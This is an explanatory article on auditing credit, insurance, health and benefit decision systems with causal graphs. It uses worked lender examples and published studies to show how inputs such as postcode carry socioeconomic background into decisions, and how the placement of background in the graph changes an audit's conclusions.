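# Using causal graphs to audit decision systems for confounding by socioeconomic background

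## Decisions, inputs and causal graphs

A decision system is a rule or model that turns recorded facts about a person into a score, a price or a yes-or-no decision. Banks use such systems to grant credit, insurers to set premiums, benefit offices to choose which claims to check, and universities to rank applicants. Each fact the system uses, such as a postcode, a credit score or an admissions test result, is an input. Many inputs partly reflect how rich or poor a person's family was, so a system that relies on them can penalise people for their family background even if family wealth is not an input. Auditors can use a causal graph to look for this problem. A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second.

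### What a decision system learns

Officials write some decision systems by hand as lists of rules. Developers fit most of the others to past cases. A lender, for example, might use its loans from five years ago, with the facts it held on each borrower and a record of whether the borrower fell ninety days behind. The outcome the lender wants to predict, written Y, is whether a person repays. The record that stands for Y in the data is called the label. The label can differ from the outcome, as when a bank error gives a reliable borrower a bad label, but confounding by socioeconomic background arises even when the two always match.

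Fitting means choosing the function of the inputs that best predicts the label. With a single input X, the function estimates P(Y=1 | X=x), where the vertical bar means "given". This is the share of people with outcome 1 among those whose input is x. Applying a cut-off to the estimate gives the decision, D. For example, the lender might approve everyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 90%.

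These models rely on association. Two variables are associated when knowing one improves a guess about the other, and an input that improves the guess gets weight in the model whatever the reason. Suppose people in one postcode miss more payments. The fitted model would be the same whether something about living there causes trouble, such as a long and expensive journey to work, or the people who live there grew up poor and have no savings to fall back on.

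### How researchers measure background

Socioeconomic background, written S, covers a person's or family's income, wealth, education, occupation and neighbourhood conditions. S=1 means a poor background and S=0 means any other. This two-value coding is crude but keeps the arithmetic readable.

Socioeconomic background has no single agreed measure. The Government Statistical Service's *Socio-economic background harmonised standard* (2023), which sets the survey questions for UK official statistics, recommends eight questions. Five concern the job of the household's main earner when the respondent was about 14. The others ask about the parents' highest qualification, the type of secondary school, and eligibility for free school meals. *Understanding a workforce's socio-economic background for change* (2021), guidance for employers from the Social Mobility Commission, a UK public body, rates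 parental occupation the most accurate measure available. Parental income is an alternative, but few adults know what their parents earned, and researchers mostly get it by linking tax records.

An auditor who knows a person's address but nothing about their family can use an area deprivation index. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *English indices of deprivation 2025* (2025) ranks 33,755 neighbourhoods in England, with about 1,500 residents each, on seven weighted domains. Income and employment count for 22.5% each, education and health for 13.5% each, and crime, access to housing and services, and the living environment for 9.3% each. But the index describes the neighbourhood, and the ministry warns against using it to identify deprived people, many of whom live in areas that are not deprived.

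Postcode is related to background because families live where they can afford to. School is related even more clearly, since school type is one of the official questions about background. A system that takes the applicant's school as an input is in effect using a recognised measure of S.

The economists Raj Chetty, David Deming and John Friedman matched more than 5 million students who took the SAT or ACT, the two main US college admissions tests, to their parents' tax records. According to the Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Strategies leveling educational playing field*, more than 30% of students from the very wealthiest families scored at least 1300 on the SAT or 29 on the ACT, compared with less than 5% of students from middle-income families. The Harvard Gazette's *New study finds wide gap in SAT ACT test scores* (2023) reports that children of the richest 1% were 13 times as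 likely as children from low-income families to score that high.

Credit history also reflects a person's childhood, not just their current income. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit bureau and census records for the US population and found large differences in credit scores by race, class and hometown. The differences emerge by age 25 and persist through life. Income and wealth account for at most 10–35% of the gaps between groups in missed payments. Bakker and colleagues use data on people who moved to estimate that childhood exposure to a place accounts for about half of the differences between hometowns. The Minneapolis Fed's article on the same research, *Why do some people pay loans on time*, notes that score gaps by parental income remain after controlling for income. So a lender that already knows an applicant's income still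 takes in information about their childhood when it adds their credit score.

### Chains, forks and colliders

Figures like these show that inputs and background are associated, but working out what follows for a decision takes a causal graph. The geneticist Sewall Wright drew the first such diagrams in the 1920s, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl later built a general theory on them. In *Causal inference in statistics*, Pearl (2009) stresses that a missing arrow is a stronger claim than an arrow, because it rules out a direct effect, whereas an arrow only allows for one, of any size.

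A path is any route between two variables along the arrows, whichever way they point. Paths are built from three kinds of shape, which determine whether association passes along a path and how adjustment affects this. Adjustment means comparing people with the same value of a variable, then averaging the comparisons over that variable's distribution.

In a chain, one variable affects another through a third, called a mediator and written W. Glymour (2026), in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, gives the example of exercise, which lowers cholesterol, which in turn lowers the risk of a heart attack. Cholesterol is the mediator here. Association passes along the chain, but adjusting for cholesterol blocks it. A comparison among people with equal cholesterol leaves out the benefit that exercise brings by lowering cholesterol, so exercise looks less useful than it is.

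In a fork, one variable affects two others. For example, income affects both diet and exercise, so people who exercise little may also eat worse, even if neither habit affects the other. Income is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables associated. Association passes along a fork too, and adjusting for income closes this path.

A collider, which is a variable that two others affect, works the opposite way. It passes no association between them until somebody adjusts for it or selects people by it. The genetics review *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* gives the example of an ear, nose and throat clinic. Suppose one person in ten has an ear infection and, independently, one in ten has a throat infection, and that everyone with either goes to the clinic and nobody else does. In the town as a whole, the two infections are unrelated. Among the clinic's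 patients, everyone without an ear infection has a throat infection, compared with only one in ten of those with an ear infection. Selection alone creates this association. Auditors often meet this problem because their data tend to cover only people who were accepted, admitted or investigated.

| Shape | Example | Middle variable left alone | After adjusting for the middle variable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
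| Chain | exercise → cholesterol → heart attack | open | closed |
| Fork | diet ← income → exercise | open | closed |
| Collider | ear infection → clinic visit ← throat infection | closed | open |

A longer path is closed if any point on it is closed. Adjusting for an effect of a collider, such as a prescription from the clinic, can open the path just as adjusting for the collider does.

The first two rows of the table have identical entries because a chain and a fork can produce the same pattern in data, in which the outer variables are associated until the analyst adjusts for the middle one. This causes a lot of trouble in practice, because an analyst who wants the full effect of one outer variable on the other should adjust for the middle variable in a fork but not in a chain. Pearl points out that a mediator passes the usual statistical test for a confounder (association with both cause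 and effect) without confounding anything. Telling a mediator from a confounder requires knowing which variable affects which.

### Backdoor paths, and setting versus seeing

A backdoor path from X to Y is a path between them that starts with an arrow into X. The simplest is the fork X ← S → Y, in which background S affects both the input X and the outcome Y. Pearl (1995) chose the name in *Causal diagrams for empirical research* because such a path enters X through the back door. While a backdoor path is open, X and Y are associated for a reason other than any effect of X.

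*Dissecting Causal Biases* (Binkytė, Zhioua and Turki, 2023) draws this fork for an imaginary hiring system suspected of favouring candidates with certain politics. Richer candidates tend to be more conservative. They also tend to come from better-known universities, which makes them more likely to be selected. A plain comparison of selection rates would therefore show conservatives ahead even if their politics had no effect on the decision.

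Pearl's notation separates two things that such a comparison mixes up, observing a variable and setting it. P(y | x) is the share of people with outcome y among those who happen to have X=x. P(y | do(x)) is the share that would have outcome y if somebody set X to x for everyone. On the graph, setting X means deleting every arrow into X and leaving the rest unchanged. If a family lives in a cheap postcode, that is evidence about its income, unless a lottery moved the family there. In that case, any difference that remains in how such families fare is caused by the place.

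Experiments measure P(y | do(x)) directly. Without an experiment, the backdoor adjustment formula can sometimes recover it from records:

P(y | do(x)) = Σₛ P(y | x, s) P(s)

Here x is the value to which X is set, y is a value of the outcome, and s is a value of background. P(y | x, s) is the share with outcome y among people who have both input x and background s, and P(s) is the share of the whole population with background s. The sign Σₛ means "add up over all values of s". The plain association P(y | x) differs from this sum only in its weights, which are P(s | x), the mix of backgrounds among people with X=x, instead of P(s), the mix in the whole population.

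Glymour retells a 1986 comparison of two kidney stone treatments that shows how much the change of weights can matter. It covered 700 patients, treated with either open surgery or a less invasive keyhole procedure. The keyhole procedure cleared 82.6% of stones and surgery 78.0%, but surgery did better for both small stones (93.1% to 86.7%) and large ones (73.0% to 68.8%). Doctors had mostly sent patients with small, easy stones to the keyhole procedure, so 77% of its patients had small stones, against 25% of the surgical patients. Stone size is the confounder and takes the place of s. Small stones made up 51% of the total, so the formula gives 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 83.3% for surgery and 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 77.9% for the keyhole procedure, which reverses the overall ranking.

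The formula holds if the adjustment variables close every back-door path from X to Y and none of them is a direct or indirect effect of X. Pearl calls these two conditions the back-door criterion. When they hold, the effect is identified, meaning that the data and the assumed graph determine a single value for it. The data must also include people with X=x at every level of s. If no well-off family lives in some postcode, records from that postcode cannot show how well-off families would fare there.

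Both conditions refer to the graph, so the result depends on whether the arrows are correct, and researchers disagree about where to place socioeconomic background. If background S is a common cause of X and Y, and X has no effect on Y, then P(y | do(x)) is the same for every x while P(y | x) still varies with x. The input X then predicts the outcome Y only because background affects both.

Some questions concern one person rather than a population, and answering them requires a structural causal model. This model gives each variable in the graph an equation that computes its value from its direct causes and factors outside the model, and it specifies a probability distribution for those outside factors. A counterfactual is the value a variable would have taken for a particular person if another variable had been different and that person's outside factors had stayed the same. An example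 is whether a loan applicant would have got the loan if she had grown up rich.

### Two questions for an audit

An auditor can examine how the decision depends on the inputs. That dependence is built into the system, so an auditor with access can read it from the code or the fitted weights. An auditor without access can often submit the same application twice, changing only the postcode, and compare the decisions. This amounts to the intervention do(X=x), where X is the postcode on the form, and it requires no theory about the applicants' lives.

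Auditors can also ask why the inputs predict the outcome, but access to the system does not help them answer. Developers fit the model to associations, and the association between postcode and repayment can be the same whether postcode affects repayment or background affects both. The resulting models would then be identical, down to their weights. Pearl states that statistical methods alone can neither detect nor correct confounding. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) makes the same point about statistical measures of fairness, which cannot distinguish one causal mechanism from another even with unlimited data. Explaining the association therefore requires a causal graph that somebody is prepared to defend. Data can sometimes refute such a graph. If the only path between the input (X) and the outcome (Y) is X ← S → Y, where S is socioeconomic background, then X and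 Y should be unassociated among people of the same background. Checking this requires a record of S, which most organisations that run decision systems have never asked for.

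## How an input carries socioeconomic background into a decision

Suppose a lender has 1,000 loan applications, half of them from people with poor backgrounds (S=1). The lender has flagged one district (X=1), where 80% of the applicants from poor backgrounds and 20% of the others live. The risk of default (Y=1) is 30% for people from poor backgrounds and 10% for everyone else, wherever they live. On the graph, this is the fork X ← S → Y, with no arrow from X to Y. The lender never asked about background, and the model's only input is whether an applicant lives in the district.

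| | Poor background | Other background | All applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the district | 400, of whom 120 default | 100, of whom 10 default | 500, of whom 130 default (26%) |
| Outside it | 100, of whom 30 default | 400, of whom 40 default | 500, of whom 70 default (14%) |

A model fitted to past loans with this pattern predicts a 26% risk in the district and 14% outside it. Both figures are accurate averages, but moving into or out of the district would not change anyone's risk.

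### Who gets refused

If the lender refuses everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, it refuses all applicants from the district, who are 80% of poor applicants and 20% of the rest. It turns away 100 better-off residents whose risk is 10% and lends to 100 poor applicants from elsewhere whose risk is 30%.

The rule lowers the lender's losses by cutting the default rate among its borrowers from 20% to 14%, but all of that gain comes from sorting poor applicants from better-off ones. Among poor applicants, the lender refuses 120 of the 150 who would default and 280 of the 350 who would repay, which is 80% of both groups. Among better-off applicants, it refuses 20% of both groups. Within either background, the rule is therefore no better than chance at identifying who will repay, and a poor applicant who would repay is four times as likely to be refused as a better-off applicant who would repay.

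Adjusting for S removes the difference between the district and everywhere else. Half of all applicants are poor, so the backdoor formula gives 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 20% both inside and outside the district. The model gives 26% for the district because it uses the district's own mix of poor and other applicants, 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.2.

### The omitted-variable formula

The gap of 12 percentage points follows from a general formula. Suppose that

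Y = bX + cS + error

where b is the effect of the input on the outcome, c is the effect of background, and the error is unrelated to both X and S. (Constant terms make no difference to the argument, so they are left out.) Background also differs between people with different inputs. If S changes by d on average per unit of X, then S = dX + r, where r is the part of S that is unrelated to X. Putting this into the first equation gives

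Y = (b + cd)X + (cr + error)

Nothing in the second bracket is correlated with X, so an analyst who regresses Y on X alone (fits the straight line with the smallest total squared error) gets a slope of b + cd instead of b. Statisticians call the extra term, cd, omitted-variable bias.

For the lender, b is 0 because postcode has no effect. Being poor adds 20 percentage points to the risk, so c is 0.2. The share of poor applicants is 80% in the district and 20% outside, so d is 0.6. The slope is 0 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, which is the gap between 26% and 14%. Since d only describes who lives where, it doesn't require X to affect S, and here the arrow runs from S to X.

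The formula assumes that background matters equally inside and outside the district. Binkytė and colleagues derive a version for two-valued variables that drops this assumption. When half the applicants live in the district, their version amounts to replacing c with the average of its values inside and outside.

### Why deleting background does not remove it

Leaving S out of the data creates the bias in the formula, even if an organisation does so to ignore background. The term cd disappears only if background has no effect on the outcome (c = 0) or is unrelated to the input (d = 0). Collecting more records without S doesn't shrink it.

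*Fairness-aware machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2017) uses ten invented salaries to show how education can carry immigrant status into a salary model. Each salary is 1,000 plus 100 for each year of education, minus 500 for immigrants because of prejudice. The immigrants in the data also have less education on average. A regression on education alone gives a base salary of 602 plus 128 for each year. The extra 28 comes from the penalty on immigrants, which appears in the regression as an effect of education. An employer who used this regression to recommend salaries would underpay people with little education, most of them immigrants, even with no record of who is an immigrant.

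Žliobaitė's remedy is to fit the model with the sensitive variable included, then replace that variable with a constant, such as its average. In the salary model, this recovers the correct 100 per year of education. In the lender's model, it gives everyone a predicted risk of 20%, because postcode has no effect of its own, so the lender loses its reduction in defaults. Fitting the model also requires a record of S, so an organisation that has never collected S has to use weaker methods.

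Treating a proxy as a case of omitted-variable bias is an old idea. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) traces it to a report in which the US Federal Trade Commission warned that an included variable may act "in whole or in part" as a proxy for excluded ones such as race, ethnicity or income. Auditors now use the formula for that bias to test real prices.

The size of d varies a lot between systems. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) examined a model built on law school data. When comparing an applicant from the highest income category with one from outside it, the model's score identified the richer one 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper's formal test still could not establish that the model predicts grades better than it predicts family income. That test result is weak evidence of a problem because only about 8% of applicants were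 in the top category, and a model can achieve a small average error on such a rare trait by giving everyone a low probability of having it.

A language model may have learned about places during training, so background can enter a decision even if nobody fitted the model to local outcomes. *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) compared how three language models handled the same symptoms with different ZIP codes. Gemini Flash inferred socioeconomic status from the ZIP code alone, with gaps of 10 points for ZIP codes in Houston and Philadelphia and 7.3 points for one in Chicago. The outputs of Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.4-mini changed with status only when the prompt stated it. An auditor who varied only the stated status would therefore miss the effect of ZIP codes on Gemini Flash.

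### Four graphs behind one prediction

Quite different explanations of why people default can lead to the same predictions of 26% and 14%. The numbers in this table are invented so that each explanation produces the same model.

| Case | Arrows | b | c | Model's predictions (district, outside) | After adjusting for S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pure stand-in | X ← S → Y | 0 | 0.20 | 26%, 14% | 20%, 20% |
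| Real cause | S → X → Y | 0.12 | 0 | 26%, 14% | 26%, 14% |
| Mixture | S → X → Y and S → Y | 0.06 | 0.10 | 26%, 14% | 23%, 17% |
| Distorted label | X ← S → label ← Y | 0 | 0.20, on the label | 26%, 14% | 20%, 20% |

The postcode the lender uses is only a proxy for socioeconomic background and has no effect of its own on risk. If it did cause risk, everyone in the district, rich or poor, would have a 26% risk, and moving out would lower it to 14%. The lender would still refuse 80% of the poor and 20% of the rest, but the better-off residents it refused would be as risky as predicted.

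Most real inputs are probably mixtures. In the table's version, living in the district adds 6 points to anyone's risk, and a poor background adds 10 points wherever the person lives. Half of the 12-point gap therefore comes from the district itself and half from the backgrounds of the people who live there.

If S is recorded and there are no other common causes, an auditor can tell these three cases apart. People of the same background default at the same rate on both sides of the boundary only if postcode is a pure stand-in, and neighbours of different backgrounds default at the same rate only if postcode is a real cause.

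A distorted label is harder to detect. Suppose a benefit office predicts who will overclaim, and 30% of claimants overclaim whatever their background. Past inspectors caught every poor overclaimer but only one in three of the others. The recorded rate is then 30% for poor claimants and 10% for the rest, the same as the lender's default rates. Comparisons within those records cannot distinguish biased detection from a real difference in overclaiming, even with S included. The office would need a second measure of the outcome, such as thorough checks on a random sample.

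### Red cars and arrests

In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) count a prediction as fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. They use two examples to show how much this judgment depends on the causal graph.

In their first example, a car insurer predicts accidents (Y) from whether a car is red (X). Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race (A) also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. With aggressive driving written as U, the graph is A → X ← U → Y. Colour is a stand-in here too, since repainting a car doesn't change how its owner drives. It stands in for aggressive driving, which the insurer has good reason to care about, but race also affects which colour people choose. An insurer that charges more for red cars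 therefore overcharges members of that race.

Kusner and colleagues then work through a linear version, with X = αA + βU and Y = γU. The Greek letters are the sizes of the effects. A regression on X alone gives a multiple of αA + βU, so the premium depends on race. A regression on both X and A gives

(γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A = γU

and race cancels out. The insurer has to know the driver's race in order to subtract the part of the colour preference that comes from it. Colour is a collider on this graph, so among owners of red cars, membership of the group that likes red is evidence against aggressive driving.

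This also limits Žliobaitė's remedy. Replacing A with a constant in the last equation would leave (γ/β)X, which still varies with race. The remedy suits the salary example because ethnicity affects pay directly in that case, and the analyst wants to remove that effect while accepting education as a legitimate reason for higher pay. In the red car example, race affects only the input. The right correction therefore depends on the graph, even when all the variables are recorded.

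The second example concerns a city that predicts crime from neighbourhood (X), using arrest records as the label. Because housing is segregated, race (A) affects where people live. Socioeconomic factors and policing practices (U) affect both where people live and their chance of arrest. A clean record means only that the police never caught the person. More police in a neighbourhood lead to more arrests, so neighbourhood is a cause of the label even if it has no effect on offending. Including race in the regression no longer cancels its influence, because race affects arrests through neighbourhood. If θ is the effect of neighbourhood on arrests, a term αθA remains in the prediction. Kusner and colleagues would have the city model the differences in enforcement and predict from those instead of using neighbourhood directly.

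How accurately arrests reflect offending depends on the crime. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) cites evidence that US police are substantially more likely to arrest minority drug offenders than white ones. For robbery and assault, it cites a study in which white offenders were, if anything, slightly more likely to be arrested. A label that combines all arrests therefore measures offending better for some crimes than for others.

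### Health costs as a label for illness

The best-documented distorted label comes from US health care. Health systems use commercial prediction tools to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments, and industry estimates suggest the tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained one widely used tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The tool was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its label was the total cost of each patient's care in the following year. Its developer had excluded race from the inputs.

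The tool predicted costs well. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Obermeyer and colleagues also had a second measure of the outcome, from diagnoses and laboratory results. At the 97th percentile, the score where the hospital enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate cost forecast underestimated how sick they were. A simulation replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in chronic conditions closed. This raised the Black share of enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

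The researchers then trained new models on the same inputs with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was worse at identifying expensive patients, as its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. A label combining health and cost cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758. Review by doctors had made much less difference. The group they enrolled was 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

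This study examines race, so it provides weaker evidence about socioeconomic background. Obermeyer and colleagues name poverty as one of two likely reasons for the lower spending. All the patients had insurance, but poor patients can still struggle to get transport, childcare or time off work. The other reason is Black patients' interactions with the health system, including discrimination and mistrust. The graph therefore has arrows into the label from both S and A, but the study doesn't estimate the size of either effect.

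Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective on Label Bias*, propose criteria for recognising a biased label from the causal graph, and try them on synthetic insurance data. An auditor who accepts the label as given will not apply these criteria. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe the hospital tool as "competently predicting the wrong thing" and argue that auditors should ask who chose the target and what the alternatives were.

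### When prediction is enough

Many developers would say it doesn't matter why an input predicts the outcome, as long as it does. This view is hard to reject because, as *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) explains, the facts most relevant to a decision are often also reliable signs of group membership, and removing them makes the decision less accurate.

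For some purposes the developers are right. A bank deciding how much money to hold against losses needs to know that about 130 of 500 loans in the district will fail, but not why. An association is enough because the label matches the outcome, the district's population hasn't changed since the bank fitted the model, and the bank isn't trying to change anybody's risk.

A distorted label undermines the argument even for someone who cares only about accuracy. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show that adding an informative input can make predictions of the true outcome worse. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Police there catch more of what people do, so the same record implies fewer offences. If neighbourhood has little effect on offending, the person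 living there is more likely than the other to be arrested again but less likely to offend again. A model that includes neighbourhood then predicts arrests better but crime worse. Assuming the prediction is linear in the input, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that dropping an input improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it is related to the label in one direction and to the outcome in the other.

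They also reanalysed a synthetic copy of the hospital data. A model with 128 inputs, which left out past costs and demographics, found more high-need patients at every programme size than the model with all 150. For crime, they combined 25,918 real felony arrests with simulated offending, since nobody observes actual offending. Leaving out location helped or hurt depending on how they assumed neighbourhood and offending were related, so the choice to include it depended on a causal assumption that they could not check against the arrest data.

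Prediction can also fail when conditions change. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, list large losses of accuracy under such changes among the main problems of current methods. If new housing made the lender's district half poor and half better-off, its default rate would drop to 20%, but a model fitted to the old loans would still predict 26%. If postcode were the real cause, 26% would still be correct. Causal relationships can change too. A recession might raise the risk for poor borrowers from 30% to 40%, and then even a model that used S directly would be wrong.

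A further problem with defending postcode on accuracy alone is that the same defence works better for S. A lender that recorded background and kept its 20% cut-off would refuse every poor applicant and nobody else, and its default rate would fall to 10%. Anyone who accepts the postcode rule but rejects that one needs a reason other than accuracy.

One possible reason is that people should be judged on things they can change. Suppose an applicant from a poor background lives in the district and asks how she could get the loan. The true answer is that she should move, which would lower her predicted risk from 26% to 14% but leave her actual risk at 30%. If the district itself caused defaults, the advice would be sound, because moving would lower her actual risk too. But her risk is high because of the family she grew up in, which she can't change.

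## Drawing the graph and placing socioeconomic background in it

In a real audit, someone has to draw the arrows that were given in the earlier examples, and the hardest choice is usually where to put socioeconomic background (S). Suppose a regulator asks the lender from the last section whether its postcode rule disadvantages people with a protected attribute (A). A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as ethnicity or disability, that law or policy forbids decisions to depend on. The auditor surveys all 1,000 applicants, so this time there is a record of both S and A.

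### From a list of variables to a graph

The auditor starts by listing everything that might affect the decision or the outcome, whether or not the lender has a column for it. An auditor who works from the columns alone will probably miss socioeconomic background. For this lender, the list is A, S, the district (X), the decision (D) and default (Y).

Real lists of variables can be long. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) groups variables into clusters and draws arrows only between the clusters. An auditor could put parents' jobs, parents' qualifications and free school meals into one cluster without having to decide how they affect each other. The method assumes that no unrecorded variable affects two of the recorded ones, which is a strong assumption for data about people's lives.

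Next the auditor orders the variables by time. A later variable can't affect an earlier one, so the order rules out one of the two possible arrows between any pair with different dates. In *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023) sort variables into tiers, and a variable may affect others only in its own tier or a later one. They apply this to the COMPAS data, court records from Broward County, Florida, that researchers use to study predictions of reoffending. They put race, sex and age in the first tier, previous offences in the second and reoffending in the third.

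People use "socioeconomic status" for both a parent's job when the applicant was 14 and the applicant's own salary today. The parent's job precedes the applicant's working life, while the salary results from it, so the two need separate places on the graph.

For each remaining pair, the auditor asks whether changing the earlier variable would change the later one if everything else on the list stayed the same. If it might, the auditor keeps the arrow, because leaving an arrow out is a stronger claim than including it. Arrows into the decision are much easier to settle, because the auditor can read them from the code. This lender's rule uses only the district, so X → D is the only arrow into D, and all the doubtful arrows are between facts about people's lives.

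Some common causes are missing from every record. For example, a factory closure may have pushed laid-off workers into the cheap district and also left them less able to repay. The auditor marks such a cause with a dashed double-headed arrow between X and Y, the usual sign for an unmeasured common cause. Leaving the arrow out amounts to claiming that no such cause exists.

The last step is to note how people entered the data. Half of the lender's applicants are poor, but only 100 of the 500 people it approves are. The lender sees repayments only from people it approved, and once the rule is in force, none of those people live in the district. On the graph, "in the data" becomes a variable, with arrows from whatever affects it. If this variable is a collider, the data may contain associations that don't exist among applicants in general, as with the patients of the ear, nose and throat clinic.

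| When it is settled | Variable | Arrows into it | Basis for the arrows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birth, or later for a disability | Protected attribute, A | in dispute | history, theory |
| Childhood | Background, S | in dispute | history, theory |
| Before the application | District, X | from S | survey, housing costs |
| Day of the decision | Decision, D | from X | the lender's code |
| Later | Default, Y | from S | repayment records of approved borrowers |

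### Three places for background

As before, the lender refuses 80% of poor applicants and 20% of the rest. According to the survey, these rates are the same whether or not an applicant has the protected attribute.

| | Poor background | Other background | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A=1 | 300 people, 240 refusals | 100 people, 20 refusals | 400 people, 260 refusals (65%) |
| A=0 | 200 people, 160 refusals | 400 people, 80 refusals | 600 people, 240 refusals (40%) |

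Poor applicants make up 75% of the first group and a third of the second, which is why the refusal rates are 65% and 40%. The regulator wants to know how much of this 25-point gap is an effect of A.

Suppose A is a disability that began in adulthood. Researchers have argued over whether poverty causes bad health or the reverse, but in their review *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* (2018), Nuru-Jeter, Michaels and colleagues judge that most of the evidence supports the view that poverty causes bad health. If childhood poverty makes disability more likely, the arrow runs from S to A, and background is a confounder: A ← S → X → D. Adjusting for S gives a refusal rate of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 50% with the disability and 50% without it. The effect of A is therefore zero, and the whole gap is spurious, meaning it comes from common causes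 of group membership and the decision.

Now suppose A is ethnicity, and employer discrimination has kept families in this group poor. The arrow runs from A to S, so background is a mediator on the path A → S → X → D. There is no backdoor path to adjust for, so the full 25-point difference between 65% and 40% is an effect of ethnicity, even though the lender never sees anyone's ethnicity.

The 1,000 records are the same in both cases. Both graphs also have the same testable implication, that A and D are unassociated among people of the same background, which holds in the survey data. The auditor cannot determine which way the arrow points by further analysis of these five variables.

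Even for ethnicity, the direction is open to argument. An applicant's own ethnicity didn't affect her parents' wages before she was born. Her parents' ethnicity affected both their wages and her ethnicity, which makes it a common cause of A and S. On this reading, her own ethnicity has no effect on the refusal, and the gap is spurious again. An auditor who treats the family's ethnicity as the attribute instead finds an effect of 25 points, because being poor adds 60 points to the chance of refusal and the two groups differ by 41.7 points in their share of poor applicants (0.6 × 0.417 = 0.25). If only half of that difference is an effect of A, the effect of A on refusals is 12.5 points.

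Background can also be the characteristic that the audit sets out to protect. S then takes the place of A, and the auditor asks how much growing up poor raises the chance of refusal. The answer is 80% − 20% = 60 points. It is the same whichever way the arrow between A and S points, because A affects the decision only through S or not at all. (Whether law or morality gives poor people this protection is a separate question.)

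| Role of background | Graph | Effect on refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confounder | A ← S → X → D | A: 0 points |
| Mediator | A → S → X → D | A: 25 points |
| The protected characteristic | S → X → D | S: 60 points |

### Race and socioeconomic status in health research

Epidemiologists face the same choice when they study racial gaps in health. They typically regress an illness on race and socioeconomic status, then interpret the coefficient on race. In the lender's data, regressing refusals on A and S gives A a coefficient of zero. If S is a confounder, A has no effect on refusals. If S is a mediator, A has no effect except through S, and that effect could still be the full 25 points.

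In *Rejoinder*, VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) say that one aim of their original article on race in regressions was to show that the meaning of the race coefficient depends on whether the analyst controls for socioeconomic status from early or later life. Nuru-Jeter and colleagues explain why. Status at birth may be a confounder, because earlier social and historical processes tie it to race. Status in adulthood is more clearly a mediator, because by then race has had decades to affect a person's education and pay.

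VanderWeele and Robinson also aimed to interpret such a regression causally without imagining an intervention that alters anyone's race. They imagined changing socioeconomic status instead, and divided the racial gap into the part that would disappear if both groups had the same distribution of adult status and the part that would remain. For the lender, giving the A=1 group the other group's one-third share of poor applicants would lower its refusal rate from 65% to 40% and eliminate the gap.

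This result is useful to an auditor who can't settle the direction of the arrow, because it holds under both graphs. It requires only that nothing else confounds the effect of background on refusals. But it doesn't answer the regulator's question about the effect of A.

Many researchers adjust for race or socioeconomic position without explaining why. Nuru-Jeter and colleagues reviewed 836 empirical studies that the *American Journal of Epidemiology* published between 2013 and 2016. About 62% controlled for race, socioeconomic position or both, and only a third of those gave an explicit reason. Over the four years, the share that controlled for them rose from 52% to 82%, while the share giving a reason fell from 39% to 22%.

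Adjusting for a mediator can make a disparity seem to vanish. The textbook chapter *Types of predictor variables* gives the example of Yehia and colleagues, who adjusted for several demographic variables and concluded that race was not associated with deaths from COVID-19. Katikireddi and colleagues dispute that conclusion. An auditor who compared refusals only among equally poor applicants and reported no ethnic disparity could be criticized for the same reason.

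The choice of socioeconomic measure also matters. Income is a poor proxy for wealth. Nuru-Jeter and colleagues report that racial minorities in the US have a fraction of the wealth of white people with similar incomes. If a lender's decisions depend on savings, an auditor who adjusts for income alone will leave some of the effect of background in the estimate for race. Their review also describes research on new mothers in California in which the presence and size of a racial gap in health depended on whether analysts used income or education, and on how they divided the measure into categories.

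### Neighbourhoods and the people in them

Two families with the same income can live in areas with very different schools, jobs and transport. Mhasawade and Chunara (2021), in *Causal Multi-Level Fairness*, therefore draw graphs with variables for places as well as people, and arrows from place to person. One of their place-level variables is neighbourhood socioeconomic status. They cite evidence that patients from poor neighbourhoods are more likely to return to hospital after treatment for sepsis than patients from richer ones, even when their individual risk factors are the same.

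Mhasawade and Chunara also extend the fairness test from Kusner and colleagues' red car example to include where a person lives. Under the extended test, a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person been in the advantaged position both as an individual and as a resident of a place.

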